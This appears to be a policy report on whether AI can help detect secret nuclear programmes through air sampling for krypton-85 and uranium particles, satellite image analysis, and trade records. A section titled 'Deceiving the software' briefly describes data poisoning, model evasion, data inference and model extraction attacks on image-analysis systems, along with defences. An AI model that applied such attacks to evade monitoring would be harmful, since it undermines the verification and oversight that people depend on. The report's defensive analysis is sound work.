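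Measuring AI's effect would mean comparing how well similar teams solve realistic production problems with and without it. Bajema and Zarka recommend a similar approach, with regular tests of many models against a fixed baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers find this hard to do alone because realistic tests need nuclear expertise and classified information that companies mostly lack. The Forum's own workshops avoided the problem by studying the security of civilian sites instead. A government with nuclear weapons could run the comparison in its own laboratories, but it would have good reasons not to publish the result.

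## Detecting gases, particles and heat

AI can do little to reduce the heat and gases that plutonium production gives off. Outsiders will notice them only if enough of what a plant releases is still detectable after the air dilutes it, and somebody takes a sample in the right place. A laboratory then has to tell the new material from what was already there, and analysts have to trace it back to a building. AI cannot change how fast the wind spreads a release, but it can help with sampling, analysis and tracing. How much it helps depends on what limits each of those steps.

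### Why plutonium is easier to sense than enriched uranium

Satellites can detect a reactor by its heat, and Kemp told MIT News that a state has no simple way to hide that heat. A reprocessing plant is harder to recognise from above. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains that such a plant gives off no distinctive heat and can resemble other industrial buildings. When he wrote, nobody had identified the plant that would have processed the fuel from Syria's reactor.

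The best remote sign of reprocessing is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor and stays in the fuel until someone cuts the fuel open and dissolves it. Filters stop nearly all the radioactive particles from this work, but krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it normally escapes. Rain does not wash it out of the air, and half of it is still there after 10.8 years. Schoeppner assumes that each significant quantity of plutonium comes with at least 128 terabecquerels of krypton-85, or 128 trillion radioactive decays a second.

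Enrichment does not split atoms, so it produces no krypton, and centrifuges give off little heat. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, writes that centrifuge plants leak very little of the uranium gas inside them. He knew of no public method for recognising such a plant from more than a few kilometres away.

### What survives dilution

In the 1950s British aircraft collected air high over the Soviet Union, and laboratories in Britain tested it for krypton-85. In the 1980s independent American scientists estimated the whole Soviet plutonium stock from the krypton-85 in the northern hemisphere, after subtracting the American share. Both efforts dealt with very large plants, and the air sampled in the early flights contained little krypton-85 from anywhere else. Estimating a country's total production also doesn't require knowing where its plants are.

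Finding one small plant is much harder because its plume thins out quickly. Schoeppner cites measurements around a reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany. Five kilometres away, instruments could detect the separation of 40 grams of plutonium a week, which adds up to a significant quantity in about four years. At 130 kilometres, the smallest detectable rate was 1,000 grams a week, or a significant quantity every two months. Local winds also matter. At Tokai in Japan, the smallest detectable rate was 6,300 grams a week at only 60 kilometres.

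At these distances, detectors can monitor a plant that outsiders already know about. Schoeppner calculates that two or three stations downwind of Dimona, Israel's reprocessing site, could confirm that it had shut down. A single detector across the border in south-western Jordan would detect the site's operation on about 10 per cent of days. Gas from North Korea's plant at Yongbyon would be detectable in Pyongyang, 100 kilometres away, on about 15 per cent of the days when the plant released it, but hardly ever outside the country. In the 1990s Russian intelligence installed American detection equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, probably to measure krypton-85.

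Detecting krypton-85 with fixed stations is expensive if nobody knows where to look. The network that checks for secret nuclear tests can cover the globe for radioactive xenon with only 40 stations, because xenon decays within days and leaves little background. But krypton-85 from a small reprocessing plant fades into the background within a few hundred kilometres, so stations would have to be about 300 kilometres apart, or roughly 110 for every 10 million square kilometres. At the test-ban network's prices of $1–2 million per station, those 110 would cost $110–220 million to build and $11–22 million a year to run. Schoeppner considers a network this dense too expensive for a treaty, though a large intelligence service might not find it so.

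### Fifty samples a day

His alternative is to collect air at random places, using aircraft or drones, and send it to laboratories. This is a form of wide-area environmental sampling, which means testing air, water or soil across a region instead of at a suspect site. The chance that one sample falls inside the plume is the area *a* over which the plume is detectable, divided by the search area *A*. If aircraft take *n* samples a day for *d* days, the chance *P* of at least one detection is

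*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*/*A*)ⁿᵈ

Schoeppner sets *d* to the time the plant takes to separate one significant quantity. A slow plant produces a smaller plume but gives searchers longer to find it. The table shows his results for a search area of about 10 million square kilometres. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how a plant releases its gas.

| Plutonium separated | Time to one significant quantity | Average detectable plume in 2018 | The same, 30 years after civilian emissions stop | Samples a day for 90 per cent certainty in 2018 |
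|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 grams a day | A year | 850–1,800 km² | 18,000–19,000 km² | Up to about 150 |
| 270 grams a day | A month | 23,000–25,000 km² | 260,000–275,000 km² | About 50 |
| 1,100 grams a day | A week | 120,000–125,000 km² | 970,000–1,200,000 km² | About 50 |

The United States and China each cover nearly 10 million square kilometres, as do, together, the ten Middle Eastern and North African states that have had or planned nuclear programmes. About 50 samples a day would therefore give a 90 per cent chance of detecting significant reprocessing in any of these areas. If a plant made a significant quantity a month, the formula implies that the chance of detecting it would pass 50 per cent after about nine days.

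At 50 samples a day, a plant making only one or two bombs' worth of material a year would escape detection about half the time. A 90 per cent chance of detecting it would take about 150 samples a day. These figures are roughly consistent if the samples miss independently. Taking 150 samples is then like running the 50-sample search three times. The chance that all three miss is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, which leaves an 87.5 per cent chance of detection.

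The agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but the result depends on the size of the plume. Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, simulated a year of weather at 16 imaginary sites and found that plumes at some of them were about half the average size. At such a site, 150 samples a day would detect a small plant only about 65 per cent of the time. Putting the average plumes from the table into the formula gives fewer samples than the published figures of 50 and 150, with about 33 a day for the monthly plant and at most 74 for the yearly one. Those published figures are best read as accurate to within a factor of about two.

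False alarms add to the work because each would need at least a repeat sample. Schoeppner counts a reading as elevated if it exceeds the normal level by two standard deviations, a measure of ordinary variation. If readings followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of innocent samples would pass that threshold by chance. That is more than one false alarm a day if 50 samples are taken daily, and more than three if 150 are.

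The laboratories could probably analyse 50 samples a day. A conventional detector handles two to six a day, so they would need 9 to 25 detectors. Newer instruments, still under development in 2018, use lasers to trap and count single krypton atoms. They need a litre or two of air, which a small drone could carry, whereas conventional detectors need at least 200 litres.

### The gas that was already there

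The main obstacle is krypton-85 from other countries' reprocessing, which has built up in the atmosphere since 1945. Schoeppner attributes more than 90 per cent of emissions at the time he wrote to two civilian sites, La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. Both sites add to the background level everywhere and send fresh plumes downwind, so he calls a search for a small secret plant in Europe virtually impossible.

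If all this reprocessing stopped, the fresh plumes would vanish within days, and searchers would need on average 20 per cent fewer samples. The reduction would grow to 60 per cent after ten years and 90 per cent after thirty. An earlier article by Schoeppner and Alexander Glaser, *Present and future potential of krypton-85* (2016), argues that civilian emissions must fall significantly before anyone can check the whole world for small plants. Closing a French reprocessing plant could therefore improve detection more than building a much better detector.

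These calculations are based on the air in 2018. Sellafield was then due to stop reprocessing within a few years, which would lower the background. Japan's large Rokkasho plant had yet to start and would raise the background once it was running.

Computer models can remove part of this background by predicting where the known plumes will go. But the predictions require the times when La Hague released its gas, and operators do not publish them. Schoeppner estimates that these data would cut the number of samples by only about 10 per cent in regions with a high background, though they would also let analysts explain some of the false alarms. AI might predict the movement of the air more accurately, but analysts would still need the operators' records to work out how much gas was in it.

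### Looking for uranium in dust

Because centrifuge plants leak so little, Kemp proposed in 2008 looking for the conversion plants that supply them. These plants turn uranium into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Any gas that escapes reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny particles of uranyl fluoride. Uranyl fluoride does not occur naturally, so it is better evidence of a conversion plant than uranium alone, which is also found in ordinary soil and dust.

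Kemp estimated the leak from a conversion plant supporting one bomb a year and simulated its spread using past weather over Texas. Uranyl fluoride from the plant would make up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air at 200 to 300 kilometres, in weather more favourable for detection than in about 70 per cent of his simulations. The method would work only if his estimate of the leak was reasonable, other conversion plants in the region did not confuse the results, and somebody developed a sensitive enough test. Several laboratory techniques had reached the necessary sensitivity for other substances, but he could not identify one that would certainly work at such a low concentration.

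Kemp's later data weakened the first condition. His 2008 estimate was based on an American plant of the 1960s that lost about 240 grams of uranium for every tonne it processed. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) reported measured losses of between 0.11 and 16 grams per tonne at three working plants. Even the leakiest lost only a fifteenth as much as he had assumed, so a test would have to be about fifteen times as sensitive to detect it at the same distance. An inexperienced operator might run a leakier plant, but detection would then depend on the operator's mistakes.

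### What machine learning adds

Recent machine-learning studies report gains in reading radiation signals, though several tested their methods only on simulated data. Rodríguez Fernández, Svinth and Hagen (2025), in *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework*, trained a neural network to recognise radioactive caesium from an accident at a nuclear site. The usual method counts bursts of radiation at the energies typical of caesium. The network also used the time each burst reached the detector. It recognised about 25 per cent of the caesium signals with almost no false alarms, compared with about 10 per cent for the usual method, and roughly halved the smallest detectable amount. It seems to have learned to judge the level of background radiation and adjust its threshold, rather than to link successive decays of the same atom as the researchers had hoped.

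A similar improvement would help much less with krypton-85. The northern hemisphere's air contained about 1.36 becquerels of it per cubic metre in 2010, so the 3 per cent measurement error that Schoeppner assumes is about 0.04. In regions with a medium background, plumes from known plants make the level vary by 0.05 to 0.5. If the variation is 0.1, halving the measurement error would reduce the combined uncertainty by only about 6 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the plumes.

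Changing backgrounds also cause trouble for detectors that move. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for vehicles that search cities for lost or stolen radioactive material. A program trained on one district may raise false alarms or miss real sources in the next. This one updates its model of the background every ten minutes, using readings from the past hour that raised no alarm, and it matched or beat older methods on simulated and real data. To reduce the risk of learning a weak source as part of the normal background, it also discards readings from just before and after each alarm. A fixed sensor could also learn a nearby secret plant's emissions as normal if the plant was already running when the sensor was installed.

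Better analysis has also improved the detection of antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit in huge numbers and that pass through almost anything. In *Physics-informed machine learning approaches to reactor antineutrino detection*, Farrell, Bergevin and Bernstein (2024) simulated a detector 16 metres wide in a deep mine, 26 kilometres from two power reactors. With one reactor running, machine learning cut the time needed to detect the other from 98.1 days to 53.7. It cut the time needed to detect both together from 7.7 days to 4.2. The authors caution that a real search would be for much smaller reactors.

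By their figures, each power reactor produces about 1,500 megawatts of heat, while a reactor making one significant quantity of plutonium a year produces about 25. At the same distance, the smaller reactor would cause two or three detections a year, among more than a hundred background events. Machine learning can reject many of the background events, but it cannot increase the number of real detections. A larger or closer detector could, but a government would have to know roughly where to build it.

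Combining different kinds of sensor may help more, at least at known sites. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (2025) describes MINOS, an American project that placed instruments around a research reactor and a neighbouring processing centre at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The instruments recorded radiation, heat, ground vibration, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and researchers used the combined data to work out what was happening at the site. The same approach could help verify that a declared plant had shut down, but it does not solve the problem of where to put the instruments in a large country.

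AI could do more for the search by helping to choose where to take samples. In Schoeppner's calculations, the number of samples rises in proportion to the search area, so ruling out half of a country halves the number needed. He suggests leaving out areas without roads, power or housing, and taking extra samples where a reading, a news report or a satellite image looks suspicious. If software could combine such clues to narrow the search to a tenth of the area, 15 samples a day would be enough instead of 150. But if the secret site were in an area wrongly ruled out, the search would not cover it.

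### Cheap sensors, and who would let them in

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret programmes from what they release into the environment. He blamed high costs, limited detectors, uncertainty about the signals, and simple countermeasures that reduce or obscure the releases. He thought more research could improve the prospects, but that countermeasures would force verification to rely on other methods in the long run. Schoeppner is more hopeful about detecting krypton because he considers countermeasures at a reprocessing plant costly and hard to operate. AI might make them easier, so finding no krypton would never completely prove that a country was not reprocessing.

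Two years later Kemp told MIT News that he wanted to get round the cost by developing uranyl fluoride sensors cheap enough to spread across a country. Each would be a sealed, solar-powered box like a small weather station, with a fan to draw in air and a radio to send an alert if it detected the molecule. Analysts would then use weather records to trace the molecule back to its likely source. If they could narrow the source to a few buildings or city blocks, inspectors could ask to look inside.

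Automated factories could lower the price of both these boxes and the parts for a secret plant, but on price alone they should help the searchers more. A small centrifuge plant was already cheap, so a lower price would not put it within reach of many more governments. High cost is one of the main reasons the sensors do not exist, and automated factories are well suited to making thousands of identical boxes. Automation's larger benefit to a secret programme is that the state has fewer parts to buy abroad, and cheap sensors do not offset that.

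Falling sensor prices would also improve detection less than one might expect. To have a sensor within 5 kilometres of every point, instead of within 40, a country needs 64 times as many. At Karlsruhe the same change in distance reduced the smallest detectable rate of plutonium production only fivefold, from 200 grams a week to 40. Uranium particles may behave differently, but halving the distance would still take four times as many sensors. People would also have to install and repair the sensors and check false alarms. A sensor for uranyl fluoride has to be invented before it can be mass-produced, though AI may speed up that research.

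However good a sensor is, inspectors need permission to use it inside a country. Kemp points out that the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA deploy environmental sensors, but Schoeppner notes that wide-area sampling also requires the approval of the agency's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit. States without a protocol have not agreed to any of this. Air sampling is also intrusive, because aircraft looking for recent releases have to fly within a kilometre or two of the ground, where the plume is still concentrated. A government might accept such flights as part of a regional ban on nuclear weapons or a treaty against making fissile material, especially if its rivals accepted them too, but it has less reason to accept them alone.

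Kemp argues that if sensors or intelligence produced a lead and a state then refused access, other governments would presume the worst. Refusing to host the sensors would reveal less, because a state with nothing to hide might also object to foreign instruments near its factories and military bases. Neighbouring countries can host sensors without the suspect state's consent, and Schoeppner's example of Jordan and Israel's Dimona site shows that this sometimes works. It works best when the plant is near a border and the wind blows towards the sensors, and poorly when the plant is deep inside a large country.

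## Satellite images read by machine

No state can stop others from photographing it from orbit, so satellite monitoring doesn't require consent. But satellites collect far more images than people can examine. Existing constellations already photograph the whole planet every day, according to *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021). If each analyst checked four square kilometres a minute for eight hours a day, covering a country of 10 million square kilometres daily would take more than 5,000 analysts. Software can do the first check of the images instead. How much this helps depends on whether a secret plant looks different from the surrounding buildings when seen from above.

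### From image to judgement

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight. The best commercial ones show details about 30 centimetres across, but they are of little use at night or under cloud. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works in the dark and through most cloud. Thermal sensors measure heat but show much less detail. The civilian instruments that Göttsche and Glaser describe had pixels 90 to 120 metres wide.

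Software lines up images from different days and corrects for cloud, shadow and snow. Change detection then compares them, in its simplest form by subtracting each pixel's brightness in one image from its brightness in the next and flagging large differences. A team at Idaho National Laboratory tried this on two images of an American nuclear power station taken eleven days apart (*Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure*, Elliott, 2022). The differences included clouds, cars and a settling basin. Because so many changes are trivial, a second program, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, has to recognise what has changed.

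Analysts save money by tipping and cueing, which Krawec (2025) explains in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*. When they see a change in a free, blurry image (the tip), they order a sharp image of that place.

The last step, judgement, depends heavily on knowledge from outside the image. Krawec's example is China's CFR-600 site, where two reactors are designed to make more fissile material than they consume. She studied the design and building history before choosing an image from December 2022, when the second reactor building was still exposed. She could tell from a curved shadow that a roof was domed. She also warns that a lack of steam does not mean the reactor is off, because it is cooled by liquid sodium and is unlikely to produce visible plumes. A program trained on reactors that give off steam, such as North Korea's, might well classify the Chinese one as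 idle.

### What the tests measured

Published tests differ greatly in how much training data the software had. *Explainability in Satellite Based Remote Sensing of Nuclear Facilities* (Avalos, 2023) tried to sort nuclear sites by type with only five different images of each. Elliott's team had 242 usable reactor sites. Two benchmarks from September 2026 started with large general models, which have already learned from huge collections of data before they are given a particular task. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) retrained such models on images of infrastructure from seven continents. *Aperture* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) gave its models no training for the task, only written descriptions of the parts each kind of plant usually has.

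Both benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the program's positive answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real cases it finds:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The figures below average this score over all types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Test | Images | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalos | Fewer than 500 in all | Sort nuclear sites by type | 40–50 per cent correct |
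| Elliott | 242 reactor sites, plus other infrastructure | Tell reactors from dams, gas plants and substations | 98 per cent of reactors correct; confusion with dams 1 per cent, with substations 2 per cent |
| Guthrie and colleagues | 18,756, with pixels 10 metres wide | Sort ten types of infrastructure | Best F1 58 per cent; airports 85, many power-sector types 28–46 |
| Mondal and colleagues | 800, for testing only | Sort six types of industrial plant, one of them nuclear | F1 80 per cent with the Gemma 4 model, 96 with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

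The last result shows how quickly general models have caught up. Gemini scored 90 per cent when given only the names of the six types. The descriptions and a method for zooming in accounted for the rest of its score.

Searching for a secret plant is much harder than any of these tasks. In every test, the image already showed a facility of one of the listed types, and the program only had to identify which one. Mondal and colleagues' program labels each image with the best match among its six types, so it would give a furniture warehouse one of those labels too. In a real search, almost all the images would show warehouses and similar buildings, and the number of false alarms would depend on how reliably the program rejects them.

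Image sharpness explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. With pixels 10 metres wide, a hall 30 metres long is three pixels long. Mondal and colleagues started with pixels about half a metre wide, but their model accepts only small images, and shrinking the whole scene reduces a gas storage tank to two or three pixels. Their program therefore picks the most promising quarter of the scene, then the most promising quarter of that, and so on until the part it is looking for is large enough to recognise. This takes at most five steps instead of 341 separate checks.

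They also found that analysts could not have relied on the model's stated confidence to rank its alerts. Gemma's stated confidence was at least 90 per cent in nearly all of 35,200 answers, and its average was the same whether it reported a part present or absent. The researchers got better results by calculating a score from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

### Why a handful of plants is a poor training set

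Avalos counts only 12 plants in the world that convert uranium for enrichment or fuel, and half were unavailable for his data set. With so few examples, a network can learn to tell them apart by incidental details such as the season or the surrounding landscape. He lists a desert setting among the features of one kind of uranium mine, but that feature would not help find such a mine in a forest.

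The six available conversion plants are also too few to test a program properly. A program that misses four plants in ten would still have about a 5 per cent chance of recognising all six, because 0.6⁶ is about 0.05. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the program would find a seventh.

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) shows that models sort radar images into 40 types more accurately when they have more examples to learn from. A general model was right about 15 per cent of the time with ten examples of each type, 62 per cent with a hundred, and 99 per cent with the full set. A model already trained on other radar images reached 52 per cent with ten examples, but had almost no advantage once examples were plentiful. Similarly, when Guthrie and colleagues removed 70 per cent of the training images, the accuracy of their best general model fell from 58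 to 53 per cent, while that of a small network trained from scratch fell from 39 to 29 per cent.

Location also matters. In one of Mondal and colleagues' comparisons, a program trained on labelled images scored 85 per cent when the training set included the country under test and 68 per cent when it did not. A secret plant is likely to be in a country with few or no known examples. The known examples are also a biased sample, because they are plants that states declared or failed to hide. A program trained on them may be worst at recognising plants that a government has hidden carefully.

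Researchers have several ways to work with a small collection of images. They can rotate, flip and blur the images, but this adds no new plants. Avalos got better results from few-shot methods, which compare a new image with a small reference set. Simulation can add different weather, light and viewing angles. But *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), which describes simulated images for a verification exercise, cautions that they are biased towards existing ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like. The image generator had learned from few images of real plants, and the team guided it with a photograph of an existing plant.

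General models offer another way around the shortage, because an analyst can describe a design in words without having a picture of it. Mondal and colleagues tested this on 100 brick kilns that had switched to a cleaner design. Adding a description of the new design raised the program's average score for recognising the switch from 0.34 to 0.73, without retraining. Inspectors could describe a suspected reactor design in the same way. The method still depends on visible parts that match the description. When the researchers digitally erased three typical parts from images of nuclear sites, the score for the right answer fell by about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

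### Watching a known site

Machine analysis is most dependable at sites that analysts already know and have old images of. Heat, parked cars and deliveries help to show whether a plant is running. Coherent change detection, a radar method, compares the fine timing of echoes from two passes and can reveal tyre tracks and disturbed soil that no camera would show. With a long series of passes, radar can measure ground movements of millimetres, including sinking that may indicate work underground. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), the IAEA uses such a series to detect undisclosed activity at nuclear sites between observations. AI can make these comparisons routinely and alert analysts to changes, which is especially valuable in places such as Iran where inspectors have lost access.

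Software can also track gradual changes that a busy analyst might never measure. Defense One (2021) reported that Stanford researchers had used a land-use program on photographs of North Korea's Pyongsan uranium mine, which no outside visitor or monitor had seen since 1992.

Satellite images don't show what happens under a roof, which is why outsiders missed the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Better analysis would show sooner that a building there was busy. It could narrow the possible explanations for the activity but would rarely settle which was right.

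### Noticing new construction

Large building projects disturb the ground for months, so software has many chances to detect them. Over two months in 2021, several teams outside government revealed hundreds of missile silos under construction in China. Morić and Korda explain that silos are hard to hide because countries build them to similar designs, usually far from cities, and because digging one leaves a lot of earth (more than 1,000 cubic metres for an American silo). A large reactor is also distinctive, at least during construction.

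One public example is closer to enrichment. In 2021 the defence publisher Janes, Stanford University and two satellite-data companies used machine learning to help identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran (Jingjie He, *The emerging AI battlespace*, 2026). The example does not show that the software could have found the site in a search of the whole country without analysts' help.

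Frequent images are most useful before a building's roof goes on, because each one is another chance of a cloud-free view inside. If the interior is exposed for 30 days and 30 per cent of images are clear, a single image has a 30 per cent chance of showing it, four weekly images have a 76 per cent chance, and daily images make a clear view almost certain. Cloudy days come in runs, so the real chances for repeated images are somewhat lower. Daily images also build an archive, so if an informant names a building years later, analysts can look back at its foundations.

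Searching for new uranium mines gives mixed results. Göttsche and Glaser describe a project that used the waste heaps at Pyongsan as a reference and searched the rest of North Korea for ground that reflected light similarly. The search could suggest candidate sites for closer monitoring. But *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites From Open Source Satellite Images* reports, from a literature review, that uranium mines have no unique appearance. The most common commercial method today dissolves the uranium underground and pumps it up through wells, so it leaves no waste heaps.

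Centrifuge plants are difficult to identify in satellite images because a plain industrial hall could contain one, and ordinary factories go up everywhere. A program can discard new airports and dams with some confidence, but it can't rule out a new industrial hall as easily.

### A plant inside an ordinary building

Recognition software cannot use a difference that is missing from the image. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this precise:

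odds after the image = odds before × (chance of this image if the building is a plant ÷ chance of this image if it is not)

If a secret plant and an ordinary workshop look alike, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the image does not change the odds, however capable the program is. AI might find faint differences, such as unusual fencing or traffic, that raise the ratio to 5. A building that began with odds of one in 100,000 would then have odds of one in 20,000, which is useful for deciding where to look next but far too low to justify an inspection. Avalos notes that the known enrichment plants have many storage containers outside and closely spaced buildings of the same shape, but a plant the size of a school cafeteria need not have either.

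Heat is not much more revealing. The National Academies' example of a centrifuge plant draws 300 kilowatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over one of the thermal pixels that Göttsche and Glaser describe, that heat comes to 20 to 40 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 from the midday sun. Sharper sensors would narrow this gap. A reactor making only one significant quantity a year gives off 25 megawatts, or at least 1,700 watts per square metre if it all escapes within one pixel. Heat probably helped to expose Kangson, so it can be useful once a building is under suspicion, but many innocent buildings also use 300 kilowatts. Allison and Herzog report early promise from combining thermal images with AI, but say that finding nuclear sites automatically remains difficult because governments deliberately obscure the signs.

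Building the plant underground hides it better once it is finished but makes it easier to notice during construction. Tunnelling produces rubble and truck traffic, and radar may detect the ground sinking. Analysts can therefore often find the tunnel, but they usually need a human source or an intercepted message to tell whether it is for centrifuges, missiles or a railway.

### If satellites become much cheaper

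AI could also increase the number of images. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, because aerospace is mostly office work. At two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. Parts are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. A country with a lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites and lidar satellites, which measure distance with pulses of light.

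The company accounts support only part of this forecast. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their current level. Reducing them to a tenth would also require cutting the remaining production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks cheaper engineering would bring down many of these too. However, launch companies are an imperfect guide to what satellites cost.

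He asks whether one power could track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to destroy them all at once. That requires almost continuous coverage, because the targets move. An enrichment plant stays in place for years, so hourly photographs of its roof would show little more than daily ones. For secret production, a dense constellation of satellites would mainly help to catch brief events, such as a delivery or a few hours of unusual traffic. It would also give more governments their own images, so fewer would have to trust what an ally chose to share.

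### Agreed monitoring of known weapons

Satellites can do much more when the watched state cooperates. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, could not be extended beyond February 2026, and Russia opposes on-site inspections. Morić and Korda propose temporarily replacing inspections with "cooperative technical means". Each side would expose its weapons to passing satellites, for instance by opening a silo chosen by the other side. AI would count and classify bombers in radar images and direct sharper cameras to read codes painted on the aircraft. As evidence that remote monitoring can catch large violations, they cite a January 2025 assessment in which the United States judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, almost two years after suspending its participation.

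They accept that satellites cannot tell a warhead from a decoy and could miss cheating that involved only a few weapons. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig propose a related way for a state to prove its restraint without any agreement, for example by displaying randomly chosen silos to show they are empty.

Both proposals concern arsenals at known sites and do not carry over easily to secret production. A government can open a silo to show that it holds no missile, but it has no similar way to show that it has no hidden plant. Agreed monitoring could still help with declared plants. Göttsche and Glaser point out that confirming a shutdown is much easier than measuring how much a working plant produces. If satellites took over some of the checks on declared plants, inspectors would have more time to investigate undeclared sites.

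### Deceiving the software

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may be as useful for hiding nuclear forces as for finding them. Many strategists expect it to make those forces easier to find, but Geist argues that states can also use it to mislead sensors and the people and machines that interpret them, which may increase uncertainty in war. He is writing about missiles and submarines in a confrontation between nuclear powers. The argument also applies to secret production, because a government only has to keep other governments too unsure to act, even if it can't make a plant invisible.

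Analysts usually guard against deception by comparing independent kinds of evidence. A disguise that works against a camera may fail against radar, and fooling both would not change an informant's report or a shipping record. Anyone hiding a site therefore has to keep several kinds of false evidence consistent for years, which is harder for a reactor than for a centrifuge plant.

Image-analysis software faces four classes of attack. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a program learns from, causing it to give wrong answers. Model evasion alters what the program is asked to classify, sometimes in ways a person would not notice. Data inference extracts information about the training images, which could reveal what an intelligence service already knows. Model extraction copies a program's behaviour by sending it repeated queries. Attackers may target digital files or physical objects. In theory,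 they could also create decoys that overwhelm analysts with false alarms, though the security implications of such camouflage for satellite monitoring still need thorough investigation.

As a defence, she proposes that organisations control data quality and access to data and models, build programs that tolerate manipulation, monitor their systems more closely, share knowledge of threats across sectors, and plan for attacks that succeed. She also wants analysts to stay sceptical of AI's answers.

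The shortage of nuclear images both raises and lowers these risks. One corrupted picture matters far more in a training set of five than in one of thousands, but people can check the origin of five pictures by hand. Large general models are harder to protect this way because nobody can inspect all their training data.

Evasion is the most serious of the four for a wide search. An analyst who studies a suspicious image can notice what the software got wrong, but if the software discards a site on its first pass, no analyst will study it. Agencies can reduce this risk by running several unrelated programs and having people check a random sample of the discarded images. They can also keep the images and search them again whenever the software improves, so a disguise has to work against later programs too. Repeating the search helps least with a centrifuge plant in an ordinary building, because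 the old images may contain nothing for better software to find.

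## Trade, shipping and purchasing records

Even a plant that looks like any other building from above needs equipment, and orders for that equipment can leave records in several countries. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) count roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over the previous fifty years. Almost all of them, they find, depended on foreign supplies in important ways. Goods for gas centrifuges dominate the smuggling cases. Purchases helped to expose the programmes in Libya and North Korea.

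Agencies have usually needed a tip to find purchases for secret nuclear programs. Baker lists informants, intercepted shipments and intelligence sharing among the methods they have used. Machine learning could let analysts search millions of trade records for buyers nobody has reported.

### From an order to a network

Albright and colleagues describe a typical network in which a state's nuclear programme gives a purchasing organisation a list of the goods it needs. That organisation hires domestic trading companies, which often place the orders through brokers abroad. Shippers and banks handle transport and payment, sometimes without knowing that they are helping a nuclear programme, and the manufacturer may believe it is selling to an ordinary civilian firm.

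A bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for a cargo, names the sender, the recipient and the goods. Company registers list directors and addresses, ship position data show where a cargo travelled, and banks can see who paid. Analysts piece together a purchasing network from details that recur across these records, such as an address shared by several buyers. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related trade, linked one room in a Hong Kong office building, and the company secretaries connected with it, to more than a decade of military-related shipments to Iran. The US Commerce Department listed the room as a high-risk address in October 2025, but one of the companies there had moved to another building nine months earlier.

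IAEA analysts compare what states declare with public trade records and look for mismatches in quantities, dates and suppliers. Mead explains in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* that the analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts. They investigate goods with many other uses, such as carbon fibre and lasers, case by case.

### The *Signals in the Noise* pilot

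National trade statistics show how much of a product a country imported but not which company bought it. Bills of lading do name the company. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot that tested whether analysts could use these records to discover unknown front companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, ran the pilot jointly with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group that held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers.

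Searching by product worked poorly because a single customs code can cover both a sensitive item and many harmless ones. Analysts instead looked at who traded with whom, starting with companies in one country that governments had already named as nuclear buyers. They identified every foreign supplier that had dealt with those companies, then every other company in the country that bought from the same suppliers. They ranked these new companies by measures such as how much they bought from those suppliers, and investigated the most suspicious using registers, court filings and satellite images.

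This took a lot of work, so the team automated parts of it. One program identified known buyers' shipments even when the buyers' names varied. The same firm may appear as "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." in one record and "Big Tech Electric" in another, and a simple search for the first name will miss the second. The team therefore trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to use addresses, goods, trading partners and other details as well as the name. The training method, positive-unlabelled learning, accounts for the fact that some of the unlabelled shipments probably also belong to known buyers.

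The team used another program, an autoencoder, to look for unusual shipments. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. It reconstructs familiar kinds of record more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a larger error indicates a more unusual record. The team trained it on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to the country's weapons programmes. They then ran it on every shipment and examined the other companies whose errors were as large as those of the linked companies.

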